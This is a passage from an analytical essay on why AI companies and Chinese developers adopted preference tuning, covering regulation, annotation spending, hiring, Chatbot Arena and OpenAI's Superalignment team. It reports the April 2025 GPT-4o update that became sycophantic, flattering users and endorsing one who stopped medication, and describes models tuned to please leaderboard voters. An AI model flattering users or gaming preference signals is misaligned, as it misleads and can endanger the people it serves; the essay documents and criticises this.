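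In December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral, a larger model, and trained its Instruct version with SFT and then DPO. In the release announcement, Mistral gave the purpose as "careful instruction following" and reported a score of 8.30 on MT-Bench, which it compared to GPT-3.5's. Mistral also noted that proper preference tuning could be used for moderation. It had evidently not relied on tuning for this, because it warned developers that without a suitable prompt the model would follow any instructions it received.

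If Mistral had wanted preference tuning mainly to protect its reputation, it would not have released the model on these terms three months after the press had criticised its predecessor. A year later Mistral was running a chatbot, Le Chat, and did want protection. It used a separate model that sorts text into nine categories and can flag unwanted content, which gave it a way to address brand safety without depending on DPO. In *Mistral Moderation API*, published in November 2024, the company said it believed such system-level guardrails were critical, and it began offering the same tool to customers.

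### xAI

Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 and announced its chatbot, Grok, in November. xAI wrote in Grok-1's model card that it had fine-tuned the model using extensive feedback from humans and from an earlier model, Grok-0. This could describe preference tuning, or it could mean that people rewrote answers or rated them for SFT. The card did not name an algorithm or give a number of comparisons. In March 2024, xAI released only the base model of Grok-1, so outsiders could not examine the tuned version.

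Musk focused more on what human feedback should not do. In April 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to lie, and that he would build a truth-seeking rival. xAI advertised Grok as witty, rebellious and willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. When users complained in December that its answers leaned left, Musk promised to move it closer to political neutrality. These remarks suggest he wanted feedback to give Grok a distinctive character, which would also help sell it.

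Musk had, however, warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and he argued that an AI curious about the universe would want to preserve people because they are interesting. When xAI announced Grok, it called human feedback essential but hard to give accurately on long programs or complex reasoning, and it proposed research on AI tools to help its human tutors check such work. Christiano had wanted to develop the same kind of assistance. xAI is therefore a poor example of a company that adopted human feedback only to make its models more useful, and it disclosed too little for anyone to judge whether usefulness or safety mattered more to it.

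### Usefulness or imitation

Zephyr and Mixtral are the best evidence that a product motive could be enough for a company to adopt preference tuning, without any concern about harm. Hugging Face measured a gain from DPO over SFT in Zephyr, and also worked to remove caution from the model. Mistral already had a chatbot trained without DPO, and added DPO to make its next one, Mixtral, better at following instructions. Hugging Face gave Zephyr away, so its product motive has to include reputation among developers.

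StableVicuna is much weaker evidence. Its developers used OpenAI's published pipeline and other people's comparison data, and they credited RLHF with the success of chatbots they had not built. They may have been right, but they would have done the same even if RLHF had contributed nothing to that success. OpenAssistant's volunteers also followed OpenAI's recipe, though they also wanted to open up alignment research. Their mixed results suggest that they believed in the method before they had evidence that it worked for them.

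The timing suggests that difficulty mattered a great deal. Open developers mostly settled for SFT while RLHF was hard to do, and began adding preference tuning within months of DPO's publication. This is how people treat a worthwhile but optional improvement to a product. Lambert, one of the Zephyr researchers, writes that many early papers offered limited SFT as a substitute for RLHF, but that later work repeatedly found preference tuning hard to do without. Some developers may have lacked the skills for reinforcement learning in early 2023, in which case their reliance on SFT does not show how much they valued RLHF.

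These groups also relied on work by people who had cared about safety. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation project and from Anthropic, and StableVicuna also used Anthropic's data. Usefulness can explain why others copied preference tuning once it existed. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether anyone would have developed it for its usefulness, and these cases can't settle that question.

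Small open projects could do preference tuning with a few hours of computing and a free dataset, so even a small gain on a leaderboard would have justified it. That does not explain why Meta and Google adopted it, because they paid for large numbers of human judgements before DPO had been shown to work. They also had to consider lawyers, regulators and their reputations, which small open projects did not.

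## Regulation as a motive: China's content rules and the Western pledges of 2023

Some large companies may have adopted preference tuning to satisfy regulators. China offers the best test of this motive because its government issued binding rules for chatbots within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. In the West, campaigners published open letters during 2023 and governments obtained voluntary promises. If any of this pressure led companies to adopt preference tuning, they should have started building pipelines for it after the pressure began, or at least once they could see it coming.

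### Ernie Bot came before the rules

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, unveiled a chatbot called Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, 106 days after ChatGPT's launch and five days before Google opened Bard. In its press release, Baidu (2023) listed six techniques it had used to train the chatbot, beginning with SFT and RLHF. It did not say how much data it had collected or what it had asked annotators to judge.

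Baidu presented language models as an opportunity that no global company should miss. It said more than 650 businesses had joined its programme since February and over 30,000 business users had applied for access within two hours of the launch event. According to The Standard's *Baidu unveils ChatGPT rival Ernie Bot* (2023), chief executive Robin Li cited high market demand. Baidu's press release mentioned neither safety nor regulation, but it was written for customers and investors, who were more interested in sales.

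Baidu was certainly thinking about political content by then. Reuters reporters tested Ernie Bot that month and found that it would not answer questions about President Xi Jinping. A simple filter could have produced these refusals, so they don't show that Baidu used RLHF to train the model to avoid the subject.

### What the Interim Measures required

China's internet regulator published draft rules on 11 April, 26 days after Baidu's launch. The draft, translated by DigiChina as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), required generated content to reflect the "Socialist Core Values". Content could not contain false information, spread ethnic hatred or encourage people to subvert state power. Companies had to submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public. If a chatbot produced forbidden content, the company had to filter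 it and, within three months, use methods such as "optimization training" to stop the chatbot from producing it again.

The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August and was milder. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), a law firm's summary, notes that the government had dropped the three-month deadline. Companies still had to correct illegal content through measures such as "model optimization training".

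Optimization training could mean preference tuning, but SFT on corrected answers would also qualify. Neither version of the rules mentions RLHF or reward models. If a company uses human annotators, both versions require it to write clear instructions for them, train them and check samples of their work. The government therefore expected companies to use annotators, but did not tell them to collect comparisons of answers.

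The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could build and tune a model privately without meeting them, so the rules affected the release of a chatbot much more directly than the decision to develop one.

The rules had a considerable effect on releases. China approved its first batch of generative AI services for domestic release in August, according to Fortune (2023). Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public at the end of that month, five and a half months after first showing it to invited users. The wait for approval is the simplest explanation for the date, though Baidu may have needed some of that time to improve the model or add computing power.

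### The thresholds of 2024

The Interim Measures set no numerical standards for how chatbots had to behave. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, set them on 29 February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The document lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and privacy violations, and requires companies to write their own test questions about them. Companies submit the test results when they register a service with the authorities.

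| What the company tests | Minimum number of questions it must write | Minimum number it must sample | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

In samples of 300 forbidden and 300 permitted questions, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden ones and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted questions must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all. The compliance motive predicts this combination of requirements. The limit on refusing permitted questions also made false refusals a problem with regulators, whereas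 for Meta and Anthropic they had mainly been a problem with users.

The first test gives a company a reason to change the model itself. TC260 defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a filter that blocks bad answers afterwards would presumably not help a company reach 90%. TC260 also tells companies to use "targeted instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning" to correct safety problems they discover after release.

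This is the closest that either the Interim Measures or the standard comes to requiring preference tuning, but TC260 doesn't say that the reward must come from people's preferences. A company can also use different measures if it explains them and proves that they work equally well.

The standard came too late to explain why the main Chinese developers began using RLHF. Baidu had announced its use of RLHF almost a year earlier, and Alibaba and Baichuan, a start-up founded in April 2023, had described their own use of it in September 2023. All three companies helped draft the standard, so TC260 may have recommended reinforcement learning because they were already using it.

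TC260 also told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive people or copy itself, which are the concerns behind the catastrophic-risk motive. But it attached no test or threshold to these risks, so a company could register its chatbot without showing any progress on them.

### How Chinese developers tuned their models

Most major Chinese developers used preference tuning once China's rules took effect, but not all did, so the rules do not seem to have made it necessary. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how Alibaba used SFT and then RLHF for its Qwen models, and *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reports the same sequence at Baichuan. DeepSeek used SFT and then DPO for the first version of its general language model, which it described in January 2024.

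The exception was 01.AI, a start-up whose chat models used SFT alone. *Yi* (2024) describes tuning them on fewer than 10,000 dialogues, each of which the company's engineers had checked. 01.AI released the models in November 2023, three months after the Interim Measures took effect, which shows that a serious Chinese developer could still regard preference tuning as optional. It doesn't prove that SFT would have been enough for a chatbot offered to the Chinese public, because publishing a model for download is not clearly a public service under the Measures. 01.AI had added RLHF by the time it published its *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) in December 2024.

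The table compares what the four developers disclosed about their aims and data.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety and political content |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | RLHF to make up for the limited creativity of SFT models | SFT data on violence, bias and pornography |
| Baichuan 2 | Prompts in more than 200 categories, meant to cover everything users need | 200,000 hostile prompts, and a safety test that includes "sensitive topics" |
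| DeepSeek LLM | 1.2 million SFT examples on language, mathematics and code | 300,000 SFT examples, including sensitive topics |
| Yi | A small SFT dataset, chosen for quality | Safety examples mixed into SFT, on subjects such as discrimination and illegal activity |

Alibaba's reasons for using RLHF were mostly about quality. Bai and colleagues at the company worried that SFT made models overfit and limited their ability to handle unfamiliar requests. They sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags so they could train the reward model on a wide variety. The two test sets they built for the reward model both have "Helpful" in their names. They asked three annotators to rank different models' answers to 300 Chinese instructions by qualities such as helpfulness and validity. When both versions of their 14-billion-parameter model were compared with GPT-3.5, the RLHF version did clearly better than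 the SFT version.

Zhipu AI, which also helped draft the standard, found a similar advantage. Its chatbot won 15% more comparisons on average after RLHF than after SFT, according to *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024). Such a gain gives a company a reason to pay for preference tuning whether or not regulators require it.

Alibaba also kept preference tuning when it changed the method. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes SFT on more than 500,000 examples, followed by DPO in two stages. The first stage used a fixed set of comparisons. In the second, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model chose the best and the worst, and Alibaba trained the model on that pair. Safety was one of seven areas the SFT data covered, alongside coding, mathematics and role-playing.

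Baichuan provides the best evidence that regulation influenced the content of safety training. Ten experts in internet security wrote the first safety prompts and then guided 50 contract workers, who produced 200,000 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. Baichuan used DPO, months after the method's publication, to fix particular weaknesses with a small amount of data. It then used RLHF with a reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. Yang and colleagues found that this safety work made the model much less harmful while leaving its helpfulness largely unchanged.

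Baichuan also built a safety test with 10,000 prompts in each of seven categories. On sensitive topics, the 13-billion-parameter Baichuan 2 chatbot scored 87.1%, compared with 53.4% for the Llama 2 chatbot of the same size. In each of the other six categories, including insults, discrimination and health, the two were within about one percentage point. Llama 2 was already a cautious model, but Baichuan had trained its model to be cautious about sensitive topics in a way that Meta had not.

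The published description of "sensitive topics" covers more than criticism of the Chinese government. It includes racial hatred, international politics, legal loopholes and relations between people and AI. Among the examples are a request to list biological weapons that create zombies and a question about whether the chatbot supports hegemonism, a term Chinese officials often use to criticise American power. None of the examples concerns a Chinese leader. Baichuan also wrote the test, so it could have favoured its own model.

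The section on discrimination fits the law more closely. Baichuan's list includes discrimination by region and occupation, which the Interim Measures also name. These are familiar grievances in China, so the company might have included them anyway, but the law gave a Chinese developer a reason to make sure its annotators did not overlook them.

Baichuan did some of its work on values without preference tuning. While training the base model, it gave extra weight to several million web pages on subjects such as policy, law and traditional virtues, from sites it considered reputable. Preference tuning was useful for compliance, but a company that wanted its chatbot to repeat approved views could also weight its training data in this way, use SFT, or filter the chatbot's answers.

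### The Western campaigns and pledges

Western companies faced much less specific demands. The table lists the most prominent public campaigns and government initiatives on AI safety in 2023.

| Date | Event | Main request or promise |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with threats to humanity | A pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
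| 30 May | A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group | To make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
| 21 July | Voluntary commitments to the White House by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic | To test models before release, protect them from theft, help people identify AI-generated content and report publicly on models' limits |
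| 1–2 November | An international summit at Bletchley Park in the UK | To cooperate on the risks of the most capable AI, including through testing by governments |

None of these asked companies to use preference tuning. The open letter called for research to make AI systems more "aligned", among other qualities. OpenAI had already used RLHF to train GPT-4, but the signatories still wanted a pause, so they evidently did not think the method was enough.

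The White House commitments could have influenced preference tuning indirectly. A company that tests a model and finds harmful answers needs to correct them, and training on more harmlessness comparisons is an obvious way to do so. But the company could also use SFT or a filter, and the commitments did not set a maximum rate of harmful answers.

These events probably did not cause the large Western developers to start preference tuning. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all had preference-tuning pipelines in 2022. Meta began training Llama 2 in January 2023 and released it three days before the White House announcement. Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the statement on extinction risk after their organisations had adopted the method.

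The timing is less clear for Google, which did not mention RLHF by name until October and so might have added it to Bard after making its promises to the White House. But Google had decided to build a ChatGPT competitor months before that. Mistral adopted DPO a month after the Bletchley summit, but said the purpose was better instruction following.

Regulators sometimes delayed a release in the West too. In June 2023 Google postponed Bard's launch in the European Union over privacy concerns. Preference tuning for helpfulness and harmlessness would have done little to resolve them, because the regulators were asking how Google handled people's data.

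### Could companies have seen the rules coming?

Comparing dates in this way may understate the compliance motive, because companies usually start preparing for a law before it is issued. Baidu had years of experience with Chinese censorship. The April 2023 draft relied on several existing rules, including the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, and requirements for security assessments of online services that could influence public opinion. Rules on artificially generated content had taken effect in January 2023, two months before Ernie Bot's launch. Baidu could therefore tell, even before the Interim Measures were issued, that a chatbot that insulted the country's leaders would get it into trouble.

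This argument is persuasive about the content of Baidu's training. It also means that Baidu may have considered regulation even though it launched Ernie Bot 26 days before the draft rules appeared. Baichuan is an even clearer case, since it was founded in the month the draft appeared and could take the rules into account from the start.

But most of these older rules had applied long before ChatGPT. If they had been enough to make companies adopt preference tuning, Chinese developers should have been using it by 2022, when OpenAI had already published the method. Baidu already had a dialogue model, PLATO, and later built Ernie Bot partly on it. The rush to release chatbots began only after ChatGPT. In February 2023, the online retailer JD.com announced that its chatbot would be called ChatJD.

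The rules mattered only to companies that wanted to offer a chatbot to the public. ChatGPT gave Chinese companies that ambition, and regulation then made it dangerous to release a model whose political content they could not control. A Chinese company that would have been satisfied with SFT might have adopted preference tuning because it expected a regulator to test its chatbot. It is hard to know how often this happened, because Alibaba and Zhipu also found that people preferred the answers RLHF produced, which was a separate reason to use it.

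Western companies had reason to expect regulation as well. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and Meta's lawyers had warned Zuckerberg about regulators. These concerns may have led Meta to collect more safety data for Llama 2, but they don't explain why it collected mostly helpfulness data.

Regulation therefore probably explains when Chinese companies opened their chatbots to the public and some of what they trained the chatbots to refuse. It poorly explains why companies in China or the West decided to build preference-tuning pipelines. Companies not subject to such rules made the same decision at about the same time, and the Chinese developers that gave reasons for using RLHF mostly cited better answers.

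## What companies paid for, whom they hired and what they measured

Most developers that explained why they used preference tuning said that it produced better answers. Their spending and hiring offer a check on that explanation, because annotators and researchers cost more than a public statement. The scores they tried to raise are also informative. Spending is hard to measure because developers rarely publish their annotation budgets, and most of the available figures come from suppliers or from journalists' unnamed sources.

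### The market for human judgements

Scale AI, founded in 2016, supplies companies with people who label data and judge the output of AI models. Its early customers were mainly makers of self-driving cars. In 2019 it also helped OpenAI train GPT-2, working with the team that later left to found Anthropic, according to *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation* (Goldman, 2024). By May 2024, generative AI accounted for 90% of Scale's business.

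The figures for Scale's growth vary in quality. *Scale* and *Scale at $760M ARR* contain estimates by Sacra, an outside research firm. The Information's *Scale AI's Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half* relies on unnamed people, and its *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets* relies on documents shown to investors. The sources on Surge AI, Scale's main rival, are a *Forbes* profile of its founder, *The AI Billionaire You've Never Heard Of*, and a Reuters report by Vinn and Hu (2025).

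| Supplier and period | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, 2022 | Revenue of about $290 million | Estimate by Sacra |
| Scale, 2023 | Recurring revenue tripled | Stated by Scale's chief executive to Goldman |
| Scale, 2023 | Recurring revenue of $760 million a year | Estimate by Sacra |
| Scale, first half of 2024 | Sales of almost $400 million | Reported by The Information from unnamed sources |
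| Scale, all of 2024 | Revenue of about $870 million | Reported by The Information from investor documents |
| Surge, all of 2024 | Revenue of $1.2 billion | Reported by *Forbes*; Vinn and Hu say over $1 billion |

The figure for 2022 is the least certain. Scale's sales in the first half of 2024 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, which implies about $100 million for the first half of 2023. Either sales fell in early 2023 from the $290 million reported for 2022, perhaps because some self-driving car programmes had closed, or the two figures cover different things. The later figures are more consistent, and suggest that most of the growth came more than six months after ChatGPT's launch. A company might need about that long to decide on a pipeline, build it and start buying data in bulk.

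Surge provides more direct evidence about timing. Edwin Chen, who had worked on AI at Google, Facebook and Twitter, founded the company in 2020, and it specialised in language and human feedback. He said in 2023 that requests had poured in after ChatGPT's launch. He had thought everybody already knew how powerful RLHF was, but concluded that people hadn't "viscerally" understood it. Chen sells feedback, so he has an interest in calling it powerful. But he was describing his own customers, who could already buy the same service throughout 2022, when the InstructGPT paper was public.

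Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024 and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). That would be about 17% of Scale's 2024 revenue. OpenAI spent far less with Scale. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025) cites one person who said Scale's revenue was running at $1.5 billion a year by the end of 2024.

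These totals include much more than preference tuning. Suppliers also sold written examples for SFT and tested finished models, and Scale still worked for carmakers and governments. A company's motive also can't be inferred from its choice of supplier. Scale served OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Anthropic, while Surge served Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. Anthropic, which had said the most about catastrophic risk, bought from the same supplier as Mistral, which had released a chatbot without any moderation.

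In 2023, people in the industry said that an ordinary comparison of two answers cost about $1. Expert ratings could cost $50 or more, and specialised written examples could cost hundreds of dollars. At $1 each, the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 would have cost about $1.4 million, although long conversations probably cost more. Reuters reports that demand for expert work surged as models improved, and that some of the people who supplied judgements for Scale had doctorates.

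A company with a product motive would pay lawyers to rate answers because lawyers are potential customers, but a company worried about catastrophe might also want experts, to study what happens when ordinary people can no longer judge an answer. One of Anthropic's projects with Surge clearly had this second purpose. Annotators answered questions about a long text with help from an unreliable AI assistant, and had to work out when to distrust it. This was research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but it was a proof of concept and probably a tiny part of Surge's sales.

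### Harmful text and computer code

OpenAI paid two groups of outside workers, one before ChatGPT's launch and one around the time it launched. In late 2021 it signed three contracts with Sama, an outsourcing firm whose workers would label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen people in Kenya did the work. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of them. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said wages were $1.46 to $3.74 an hour and that its rate also covered costs such as managers and infrastructure.

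The workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama put the number at 70. All four said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of sexual abuse. Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, after OpenAI also asked it to collect violent and sexual images. Employees told Perrigo that managers instead attributed the cancellation to bad publicity about Sama's work for Facebook.

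The contracts were worth about $200,000, but OpenAI put their final value at about $150,000 because of the cancellation. At $12.50 an hour, the lower sum bought about 12,000 hours of work. OpenAI confirmed that the labels had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic text, which it later built into ChatGPT, and to efforts to remove such text from training data.

The workers were labelling examples for a filter, which is not preference tuning. The contracts show that OpenAI was paying to reduce harmful output a year before ChatGPT, when its customers were software developers. Perrigo writes that GPT-3 had been hard to sell because it was prone to making violent, sexist and racist remarks. The filter therefore had an obvious commercial use, and it also protected users.

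OpenAI's next known wave of hiring was much larger, with roughly 1,000 contractors taken on in Latin America, Eastern Europe and elsewhere in the six months to January 2023, according to Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023). OpenAI had only 375 employees at the time. About 60% of the contractors labelled data such as images and audio. The other 40%, or about 400 people, were programmers who created examples of software engineering for OpenAI's models to learn from.

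A developer in South America described the unpaid five-hour test for this work. He had to explain in written English how he would approach a coding problem, then solve it. If he found a bug, he had to describe what was wrong and how to correct it. This resembles writing examples for SFT. Semafor does not mention anyone ranking answers, and OpenAI declined to comment.

About ten times as many people were therefore writing code for OpenAI as had labelled harmful text in Kenya. This suggests that OpenAI was already paying for commercially useful abilities in 2022, before it knew that ChatGPT would succeed. The ratio doesn't show how much OpenAI cared about products relative to safety, because nobody has disclosed what the programmers cost or how many hours they worked, and a filter may need far fewer examples than a model that must write good programs.

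### What the job advertisements asked for

Job advertisements could show whether companies placed preference tuning in product teams or safety teams. The examples here are too few to show how hiring changed over time, but they show that employers differed in what they wanted from the people they hired.

DeepMind used its Sparrow announcement in September 2022 to recruit for its alignment team. A few months later, an outsourcing agency advertised in Spanish for a Python developer to work for OpenAI, promising "world-class AI technology" that would make the world better and more efficient. In May 2023 Scale began advertising on its website for people to train AI in subjects from chemistry and accounting to sports journalism. It offered $45 an hour for law and $25 for poetry. Goldman reports that by May 2024, advertisements for similar expert work typically offered $30 to $60 an hour.

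Scale's advertisements covered the kinds of subjects people might ask a chatbot about. This suggests that its customers wanted the data for products, but the advertisements don't identify the customers or the teams that would use it. Even when the employer is known, the work can give a misleading impression of its purpose. One contractor in Texas found work through a generic advertisement and joined an online group of 1,500 people training a chatbot, which she later learned was Sparrow. She earned about $14 an hour for choosing between its answers. To her it was much like any other chatbot job, although researchers had started the project partly to learn how to supervise much more capable AI.

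In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to study how to control AI far more capable than people. Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team, whose work had included training models with human feedback, joined the new group, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI kept using RLHF for its products after they moved, so the method no longer depended on the alignment team.

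### Superalignment

OpenAI's new Superalignment team is the best hiring evidence that the company was motivated by concern about catastrophic risk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, set a goal of solving the problem of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and invited machine learning researchers to apply. It argued that methods such as RLHF would not be enough because people could not supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

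The team's plans included deliberately training misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them. A company interested only in a pleasant chatbot would have little reason to pay for this research. But the announcement also helped OpenAI recruit from the safety community and reassure regulators, so the promise by itself was weak evidence of a wider interest in safety. Keeping the promise at the expense of OpenAI's products would be stronger evidence.

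OpenAI had promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Fortune (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the work, and one said nobody had told the team how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total supply later quadrupled, the promised amount would be 5% of the new total.

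All of these people told Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. It had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and got far less than it had expected. This did not necessarily break the four-year promise, because the team lasted only about a year and OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the computing later.

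Sutskever and Leike announced in May 2024 that they were leaving, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. Altman replied to Leike, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do and saying it was committed to doing it. Altman and Brockman then defended OpenAI's record in a joint statement, citing its work on safe deployment and its calls for international governance of AI.

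John Schulman, who already co-led the team that tuned OpenAI's models after their initial training, took charge of the research on risks from more capable models. He was now responsible for both the products' behaviour and longer-term risks. This could have brought safety research closer to the models people used, but it could also have made that research easier to postpone whenever a product needed attention.

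Leike had lost an argument inside OpenAI and joined a competitor, Anthropic, later that month, which may have biased his criticism. But he had worked at OpenAI for years, and the people who spoke to Fortune supported his complaint about computing. The episode is good evidence that some senior people at OpenAI were seriously worried about catastrophe but did not control the budget. It is less relevant to why OpenAI used RLHF, because Superalignment was set up to work on problems that RLHF could not solve.

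### Chatbot Arena

While OpenAI was setting up Superalignment, other developers were becoming interested in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots that researchers and students at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in May 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous brand gains no advantage. The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

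The organisers turn these votes into ratings with the same Bradley-Terry model that developers use to train reward models. On the scale they use, the chance that model A beats model B, leaving out ties, is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model rated 1,300 should beat one rated 1,200 about 64% of the time. With a lead of only 20 points it should win about 53% of the time, which few users would notice but which might decide first place.

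Arena gave companies a new commercial reason to use preference tuning. The website measures how much people like a model's answers, which is what preference tuning improves. A company could pay for comparisons and see the result in a public ranking. In January 2024, Google's Jeff Dean celebrated when a new version of Bard reached second place. That August, xAI used the ranking to promote Grok-2, which it had tested on the site under another name.

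The votes also have some of the weaknesses of paid annotation. Visitors choose their own prompts, seldom have time to check a long answer, and may prefer one that merely looks thorough. In August 2024 the organisers tried to separate content from style by adjusting the ratings for length and formatting. Some small models fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The original ratings therefore gave companies some reason to make answers longer and more elaborate, whether or not they became more useful.

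In April 2025, Meta advertised a rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it near the top of the leaderboard. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released for download. The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. When they tested the public version, it ranked about thirtieth.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was wider than one model. They found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and they counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and each rating has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest-rated one will appear, on average, about 20 points better than it is. If the versions differ in quality, the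 company also learns which kind of answer voters like.

Large companies also received more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models that anyone could download had received 29.7% between them. In one of their experiments, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test that uses prompts from the site. This shows that training on voters' prompts can improve a model's score on similar prompts, though not necessarily on other tasks.

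Arena's organisers disputed the study, saying that it contained factual errors, that any developer could submit models for testing, and that they had published their policy on private tests in 2024. They did not consider it unfair for some companies to submit more models than others, and argued that testing before release helps developers find out which version people prefer. That is a reasonable purpose, but choosing the best of many results still gives a developer an advantage. New votes after release can correct a lucky rating, but not a model's habit of writing to please voters. Many of the study's authors also had an interest in its findings, because they worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the site.

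The companies' behaviour shows how much they valued a high Arena rating. This helps to explain why they kept spending on preference tuning once they had competitive chatbots. It can't explain why OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta first chose the method, because all four had begun work on their chatbots before Arena opened.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI collected its own votes from ChatGPT users, who can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These ratings cost the company almost nothing compared with hiring annotators. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained on the ratings more directly than usual. The model became sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. People posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and supported a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication.

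OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When it trains an update with reinforcement learning, it combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed its use of memory and newer data. Each change seemed helpful when tested separately, but OpenAI thought together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

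A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose

total reward = main score + w × user rating,

where w is the weight given to the new signal. An honest criticism of a business plan has a main score of 0.8 and a predicted user rating of 0.4. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With w at zero the criticism wins, by 0.8 to 0.6. With w at 0.5 the flattery wins, by 1.05 to 1.00, although the main score has not changed. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

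Before the release, expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone. But its scores on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy internally, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

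OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It said the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, raising concerns about mental health and emotional dependence on the chatbot. It promised to give testers' judgement more weight and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the numerical results looked good.

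OpenAI followed the users' ratings despite the testers' unease, which shows how strong the product incentive had become by 2025. The episode also shows that the incentive has limits, because users complained loudly about a model trained to please them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, perhaps to protect vulnerable people, to stop the ridicule, or to keep customers who wanted reliable advice.

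The April 2025 mistake bears out Christiano's warning about answers that look fine but are bad, but it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted in 2022. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it had chosen its annotators carefully, had no mass audience, and employed an alignment team that published the method's faults. By April 2025 it had hundreds of millions of users and strong competitors, and Leike and Schulman had both left. Different managers could have made the same mistake even if the company had adopted RLHF for entirely different reasons.
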